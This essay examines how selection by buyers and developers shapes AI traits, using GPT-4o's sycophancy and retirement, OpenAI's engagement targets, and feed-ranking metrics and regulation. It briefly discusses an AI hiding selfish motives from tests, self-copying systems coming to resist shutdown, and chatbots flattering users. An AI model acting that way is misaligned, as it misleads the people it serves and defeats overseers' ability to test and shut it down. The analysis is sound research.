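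On this account, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. When Boudry and Friederich wrote, people fully controlled which AI systems were developed and released. They argue that the result depends on what the breeder wants, so selfishness isn't the default. They don't claim that human control makes AI safe, because breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

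They argue that markets can also select for safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer, with help from regulators and better engineering. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Customers can select for safety here because they fear crashes and hear about them. But people tend to rate flattery highly, as they did in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. People can favour a harmful trait when they enjoy it or when someone else suffers the harm.

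Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin called breeding without a plan "unconscious selection". Owners keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to. A company that picks model versions by user retention can do the same on a much larger scale.

This is more likely when developers don't understand the systems they are breeding. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is opaque, but reply that early breeders knew nothing about genes either and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. They don't think such ignorance makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. That seems right for poisonous potatoes, which nobody wants to plant again. But if an unforeseen trait makes a potato sell better, the farmer will plant more of it.

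### Harmful traits that tests miss

Developers may try to remove harmful traits by testing models before release. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish AI could understand the tests and hide its motives. They reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which the argument was supposed to explain. For natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding.

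A test can miss a trait even when nothing is trying to hide it. Suppose 10% of candidate models have a harmful trait that makes users like them more, so developers are 10% more likely to keep and copy them. In half of these models the trait is obvious, and a safety test catches 90% of them. In the other half it appears only in unusual conversations, and the test catches 5%.

After one round of testing and copying, the harmful share falls from 10% to 6%. But each round multiplies the ratio of hard-to-detect harmful models to harmless ones by 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045. By the sixteenth round, the harmful share is above 10% again, and the test misses nearly all of the remaining harmful models.

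The developers in this example fail only because they never improve the test. If they caught one in ten of the hard-to-detect models instead of one in twenty, the share of those models would shrink. Boudry and Friederich are therefore right to ask why developers wouldn't respond. One reason may be that they don't know there is a problem, since standard tests can miss harmful replies, as they did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

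### Buyers, developers and systems that copy themselves

The effect of selection on a harmful trait depends partly on who does the selecting.

| Who selects | Basis for selection | Works against a harmful trait when | Favours it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Their own experience of a product, and its price | They notice the harm and blame the product | They enjoy the trait, or others suffer the harm |
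| Developers | Tests, usage data, revenue | Tests catch the trait and a failed test stops the release | The trait raises usage and tests miss it |
| Nobody, because systems copy themselves | Whatever helps a copy survive and spread | The trait makes copies easier to find and remove | The trait brings in resources or prevents shutdown |

Developers know more than buyers, and they can refuse to release a model that buyers would love. But they need buyers' money, so they may end up selecting for the same traits buyers do.

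If systems copied themselves without supervision, people would lose control over which traits spread. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that in that situation, systems that competed for computing time and money over many generations would probably come to resist being switched off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures, and says it works in computers as well as in living things. His disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore mostly about whether people will keep control of the copying.

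Evolution needs variation as well as copying, and Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses reproduce without mutating. Intelligent systems might also plan their own successors, in which case selection would no longer be blind, even though people had lost control of it. However, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses a warning from newer work on "evolvable AI" that the risks could arise long before AI exceeds human cognitive abilities.

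### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

Customers may want to keep a model that its developer has withdrawn, as happened with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind the sycophantic update of April 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and by 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and said the company would "watch usage" to decide how long to keep it. Four days later, GPT-4o was available by default to all paying ChatGPT users.

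Some of the complaints were ordinary. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, OpenAI had replaced the menu of models with an automatic switch, which disrupted some people's working routines, and several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. The switch also failed for part of a day, and Altman said in a post that Willison reproduces that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

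Other users wrote as if they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, which said that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool" and had helped with anxiety and depression. Altman wrote on 11 August that people's attachment to particular models seemed different from and stronger than their attachment to earlier technology (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*).

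On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as creative work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It added that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now choose a friendly style and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

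This figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because free users couldn't choose it and paying users had to select it from a menu. OpenAI may also have had reasons other than low use to retire it. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* reports that officials said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain, which OpenAI left out of its announcement. Futurism reports that nearly a dozen lawsuits over GPT-4o accused the company of pursuing engagement at users' expense.

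OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in response to customer demand. Customers wanted it partly for its warmth, and some were attached to it. Users' reliance on the model helped keep it running for another six months, without any action by the model itself. Hendrycks expects much the same of systems that people find hard to give up.

The public evidence doesn't show how much of the protest over GPT-4o's removal came from users who liked its warmth and how much came from users who depended on it. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. People who depend on a model have the most reason to protest when it disappears, so they may have had influence far out of proportion to their number. OpenAI could check this by comparing cancellations among users who showed signs of attachment with cancellations among those who used GPT-4o mainly for work.

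GPT-4o's retirement supports Boudry and Friederich, since the developer could withdraw a model that some users loved. But OpenAI had already passed some of GPT-4o's appeal on to later models, so a trait can outlast the model in which people first valued it. One of these later models, GPT-5.1, left ChatGPT in March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some users also tried to preserve GPT-4o by building their own versions.

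### Whether competition changed how ChatGPT behaves

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's targets comes from the New York Times. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on the newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that the company began tracking hourly to monthly use in early 2023, which was "controversial at the time". A spokeswoman said OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because this shows ChatGPT is useful.

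Return visits may also come from people who are doing badly. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but a company that rewards frequent use will count them as a success in either case.

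A harmful trait can also persist because it comes with a useful one. After withdrawing the sycophantic update in April 2025, OpenAI went back to a version from March, although Altman had said the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This resembles what biologists call hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one.

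With GPT-5, OpenAI had selected against sycophancy. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found the new model better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But according to four unnamed employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

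In the same month, Altman said publicly that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. The timing fits with competition having made the chatbot friendlier, but users had been asking for a warmer model since August, so OpenAI might have made the same change without a growth target.

In December Altman sent staff a "code red" memo about the threat from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) quotes his call for "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings. Such ratings had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, but they had also raised engagement. An unnamed person who worked on the model called the increase in daily users a "'wow' bump". Fortune (2025) reports that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, publicly described the effort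 as a push to improve parts of the models faster.

The memo is better evidence of what OpenAI intended than of how ChatGPT then behaved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*, Altman told staff in February 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. But growth can't show whether people came back for a warmer tone or for better answers. To show that the new training made ChatGPT more sycophantic, researchers would have to test the versions from before and after it on the same conversations.

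Advertising could give chatbot makers the same reason social media companies have to prolong each visit. But competition delayed OpenAI's work on advertising. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Sam Altman told staff to put off work on advertising and autonomous agents so they could concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

The best-documented change is that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped the personality of later models, which OpenAI announced itself. The reports of the growth target and the "wow" bump rely on unnamed sources, and neither shows a change in what ChatGPT wrote. Nearly all of this evidence concerns one company, while Hendrycks's argument is about what happens across many companies. Companies differ in how they guard against sycophancy. Anthropic, for example, had a test for it in 2022, years before OpenAI did. To find out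 whether such caution puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, researchers would have to compare how user numbers and revenue change when different companies make their chatbots less flattering.

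## What happens when the metric is changed or constrained

A company whose metric selects for clickbait or flattery can try to filter out that content, or it can change the metric. It can ask users what they thought of a post, wait a year before judging a new feature, favour posts that political opponents both like, or let users describe the feed they want. Governments have begun to demand some of these changes. All of these approaches still rely on proxies, which people can learn to game.

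### How much weight a signal deserves

Feeds on X and Facebook score posts by adding up predicted user actions, each with its own weight, so the simplest way to change the metric is to change the weights. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) asks which weights serve a user best. In its model, two producers compete to have their post shown first in a user's feed, and on reflection she would value one post more than the other. The platform can't observe that value and can only predict what she will do.

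In the model, each action has three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to take the action on the better post than on the worse one. Variance is how much the program's prediction of the action would change if it had learned from different data, and it tends to be high for rare actions. Strategy-robustness is how much effort a producer needs to provoke the action without improving the post.

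If producers don't manipulate anything, the best weight for the user is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by variance:

$$w_j \propto \frac{\mathrm{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose a click has a value-faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1. A predicted answer to "Was this worth your time?" is three times as faithful but much harder to predict, with a variance of 9. The formula gives the click a weight of 1 and the survey answer a weight of 3/9, so the click should count three times as much.

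| Weight on click | Weight on survey answer | Chance that the better post ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76% |
| 0 | 1 | 76% |
| 1 | 3 | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 81% |
| 3 | 1 | 84% |

Weighting the signals by faithfulness alone (the third row) would do little better than using only clicks. If the company collected enough survey answers to cut their variance to 3, the best weights would be equal, and the better post would rank first 92% of the time.

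Strategy-robustness makes no difference to the user in this model. Both producers put the same effort into manipulation, so their efforts cancel out and only the producers lose. But this assumes that manipulation is equally hard for both and doesn't make the posts worse. In the creator game by Immorlica and colleagues, manipulation does make a post worse for its reader, so a real platform has more reason to avoid signals that are easy to game.

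Milli, Pierson and Garg tried their formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. They treated a "love" reaction as the sign of real value and judged the other reactions by how closely they tracked it. Their weights selected links with more value by this measure than Facebook's own weights did. The selected links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality websites. The value result depends heavily on the choice of "love", since people can love a false story. The other two results are more convincing because their measures came from fact-checkers and independent quality ratings. No user saw the resulting feed, so the test doesn't show how people or publishers would have responded to it.

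### Surveys and quality scores

Much of the evidence on signals other than engagement comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a private workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts. A platform asks a small random sample of users about a post, trains a model to predict the answers, and adds the predicted answer to the post's score.

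Surveys are a faithful but noisy signal. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. The wording of a survey also affects its results. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube tried to avoid this with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

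Creators can't easily game these surveys, because the platform decides whom to ask. But the platform can game them by testing questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a decision it has already made. Former employees have said that Facebook chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook changed its ranking of political posts to include predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told a workshop that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

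A quality score rates the post itself, regardless of who will see it. For example, Google pays people to rate search results, and YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist. Workshop participants often found that low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement, so a platform that adds a quality score usually loses some engagement at first, though several companies have seen that loss reverse.

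| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality scores from one group's ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
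| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining searches | Users came back less often |

The Facebook test of quality scores has the longest follow-up. Most of its effect came from removing two scores, one for clickbait and one for websites stuffed with advertisements. A team that judged the test after a month would have concluded that clickbait was good for the company.

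In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), former Meta employee Ravi Iyer says it is hard to convince colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years. The four cases come from company accounts and leaks, mostly without margins of error, and companies prefer to publicise changes that worked.

### Long-term retention and holdout groups

To see a delayed effect, a company needs a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get a change while everyone else does. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts, most from online platforms, know about such tests. Large platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year, and most last two weeks or less. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more.

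The experts mostly agreed that a change that looks good after a week rarely turns out bad in the long run. Netflix found that decisions based on two weeks of data matched decisions based on two months of data in 95% of 200 tests. The experts also thought that published work exaggerates reversals, because reversals make better stories.

This weakens the claim that short tests routinely mislead companies. But the experts said reversals are more common for a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality, which matter most for clickbait. Two months may also be too short, since the results of Facebook's clickbait test still looked good after one month but had reversed within two years.

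A short test can badly underestimate the size of an effect even when it gets the direction right. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the rest builds up at the same proportional rate, a two-week test detects only about 28% of the full effect. A genuine improvement in retention may therefore look too small to pursue.

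Instead of waiting to measure long-term use, companies try to find early signals that predict it, but such a signal can be misleading. Pinterest found that people who clicked on more images were more likely to become regular users. But *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that, once the company accounted for how many images each person had seen, people who clicked more than average were less likely to become regular users. Saving images still predicted lasting use.

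A better signal can produce the trade-off that the workshops described. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) tested recommendations optimised for people's behaviour over the next 60 days. Each recommendation led to 7% more active days over that period, but people discovered slightly fewer new shows.

Staff can also game the early signal. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification that day, but the figure then no longer predicts day-60 activity. Sigerson and colleagues call this "metric gaming".

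### Is retention a better proxy?

Retention is better than clicks at detecting harm that makes people leave. Clickbait, for example, annoys people, and they eventually come back less often. Jonathan Stray, one of the organisers of the 2024 workshop, told Hendrix that someone who returns for months or years is probably getting something out of the product.

Retention is slower than clicks but has the same defect for harms that don't make people leave. In the earlier example of a company that kept adding features, retention would have fallen only at the forty-first, after the first forty had removed nearly all of the user's benefit. A chatbot that a lonely user comes to depend on may have excellent retention, and so may a feed that has become a habit.

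A year-long test can even reward a product for making its users easier to please, which context swapping would prevent.

A company could also survey both groups about their well-being, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift well-being and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a six-month holdout group. Narrower questions are better at detecting changes, such as a drop in the unwanted messages teenagers get from strangers.

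*Better Feeds*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), proposes that platforms run 12-month holdout tests continuously, publish the results and let independent auditors check them. This would at least give outsiders the evidence that companies now keep to themselves.

Holdouts raise an ethical problem when the change is intended to protect users. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal review found TikTok had withheld changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, was in that group. This doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. A control group that large is hard to justify statistically, because about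 157,000 people in each group would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. A company could use a smaller group, leave out minors, and end the test as soon as the results show that the protection works.

### Bridging-based ranking

Ordinary engagement ranking counts approval from a post's natural supporters the same as approval from anyone else. Bridging-based ranking instead favours posts that people on opposing sides both value. Suppose 30% of left-wing users and 2% of right-wing users like one post, while 12% of each group like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post wins an engagement ranking, averaging 16% to the second's 12%. A simple bridging rule could score each post by its lower figure, and the second post would then win, 12% to 2%.

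The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which adds users' corrections to misleading posts. Its program works out from past ratings what divides the raters and favours notes that both sides find helpful. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that such notes did better on both helpfulness and correcting false information. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically diverse audience were more respectful and drew less bullying.

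Both are correlations between diverse approval and quality, not tests of what happens to a whole feed. The closest test is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge by Stray and colleagues, in which five rankings slightly reduced affective polarization on average. Two of the rankings were based on bridging language in the text of posts rather than on who had approved of them.

Organised users could game the bridging rule by pretending to belong to the other side, though they would first have to rate posts convincingly for some time. Creators could write posts that both sides like because they attack a third group. Even without gaming, the rule could disadvantage an accurate report that embarrasses one party, because that party's supporters may give it little approval. Bridging therefore seems safer as one signal among several, particularly for comments and corrections, than as the only rule for a news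 feed.

### Feeds that users choose

Few people choose their own feed when given the option, which limits how far user choice might avoid the question of which proxy is best. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users touch any ranking control apart from the follow button. When a Meta setting that hid like counts was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Making controls more visible increases their use, and did so tenfold on one platform.

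People who do choose may struggle to explain what they want. For *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues asked 400 people to describe a feed of Bluesky posts. A language model then interviewed some of them about details they had missed, such as how much sarcasm they would tolerate in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, and 29% preferred the one based on their original description. People who revised their descriptions without an interview were split almost evenly between the revised and original feeds.

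The interview helped, but nearly a third of the people who used it liked the resulting feed less. The study also compared feeds in a single sitting rather than over months. People could also ask for a feed full of attacks on their opponents, as some participants in the Twitter audit probably would.

Users can abuse controls when their choices affect what others see. People report or block posts to harm a rival or a cause they dislike, so some platforms limit how much each person's signals count. Creators can also tailor their posts to a popular custom feed once they know its rules.

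### Rules in the European Union

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to keep them safe. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that guidelines from July 2025 suggest adapting recommender systems to reduce exposure to harmful content. The guidelines aren't binding, and Galissaire doesn't name a metric. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user.

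The European Commission, which enforces the Act on the largest platforms, has gone further in its case against TikTok. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that features such as infinite scroll put users into "autopilot mode" and that TikTok's design broke the law (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). That finding concerned features rather than the ranking metric. A second one, in July, concerned protections for minors' accounts.

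A third finding, on 6 November, did concern the metric. The Commission said the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the For You feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness or body image. Officials told Martin they believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere against engagement-based recommendation itself. They had analysed about 20,000 videos, choosing ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules, and kept their test methods secret so platforms couldn't game them.

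The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* lists switching off viewing time as a signal among the possible remedies. The theory of weights suggests that dropping it everywhere would make recommendations less accurate, because viewing time is plentiful and much less noisy than survey answers. But for someone with an eating disorder who lingers on weight-loss videos, longer viewing may indicate that they value a video less (negative value-faithfulness). In that case, switching off the signal for certain subjects or vulnerable users would help those users without making everyone's feed less accurate.

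All three findings are preliminary, so none has yet forced a redesign whose effects anyone could measure. TikTok calls the November statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The Commission replies that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. TikTok's owner reportedly hoped to reach a turnover of $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

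The Commission also proposed a KIDS Act in September 2026, but it is not yet law. It would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Depending on the final wording, a platform might comply by adding a survey signal with a tiny weight. The proposal would also require AI companions to be off by default for minors and ban the companions from simulating relationships in ways that create emotional dependency (Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*).

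### State laws in the United States

Moehring and colleagues counted more than 75 bills on social media algorithms introduced in American states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged many of those in court.

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both passed in 2024, prohibit "addictive feeds" for minors without a parent's consent, roughly meaning feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user. New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of the California law stand for now but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default.

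These laws restrict personalisation rather than engagement. A feed that showed every teenager the most-liked posts in the country would still reward whatever gets likes, but it appears to fall outside the definition because it uses no information about the individual.

The closest evidence of how a chronological feed would affect teenagers comes from experiments on adults. In 2020, users given one spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Teenagers might respond similarly, though some would probably move to other apps. The chronological feed in that experiment also contained more untrustworthy content, and Moehring and colleagues object that such feeds reward accounts that post constantly. They would prefer that platforms give minors a feed optimised for long-term value, and use a non-personalised feed if they don't know enough about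 what benefits those minors.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if they could otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users known to be minors to take a break. The law doesn't restrict the metric, so a company can still train a companion on conversation length or retention. An early version of the bill would have required operators to prevent features that encourage more engagement, but legislators removed that requirement.

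### Speech, cost and choice

Platforms argue that ranking is editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court largely accepted this for feeds that apply a company's own content standards, but did not decide whether it holds for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company that says its algorithm gives people what they click on may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that ranks by quality. Rules about which signals a feed may use are easier to defend than rules about which views it may show, although they can still affect lawful speech, such as videos about sadness that help people.

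Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for TikTok. Article 28 exempts most small firms, but National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act* points out that the proposed KIDS Act would not. The Act's design rules would change how products are built, and checking children's ages means checking adults' ages too, which puts everyone's privacy at risk. Regulators could reasonably limit audits and year-long holdouts to the largest platforms, which already have the staff and enough users to run them.

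Some users like personalised feeds and would object to losing them. This is a good argument against banning such feeds for adults, whose feeds the state laws do not restrict, but a weaker one for keeping the current default. Because so few people change their settings, the company chooses for nearly everyone. A rule that set a different default but let people switch back would take little away from those who care.
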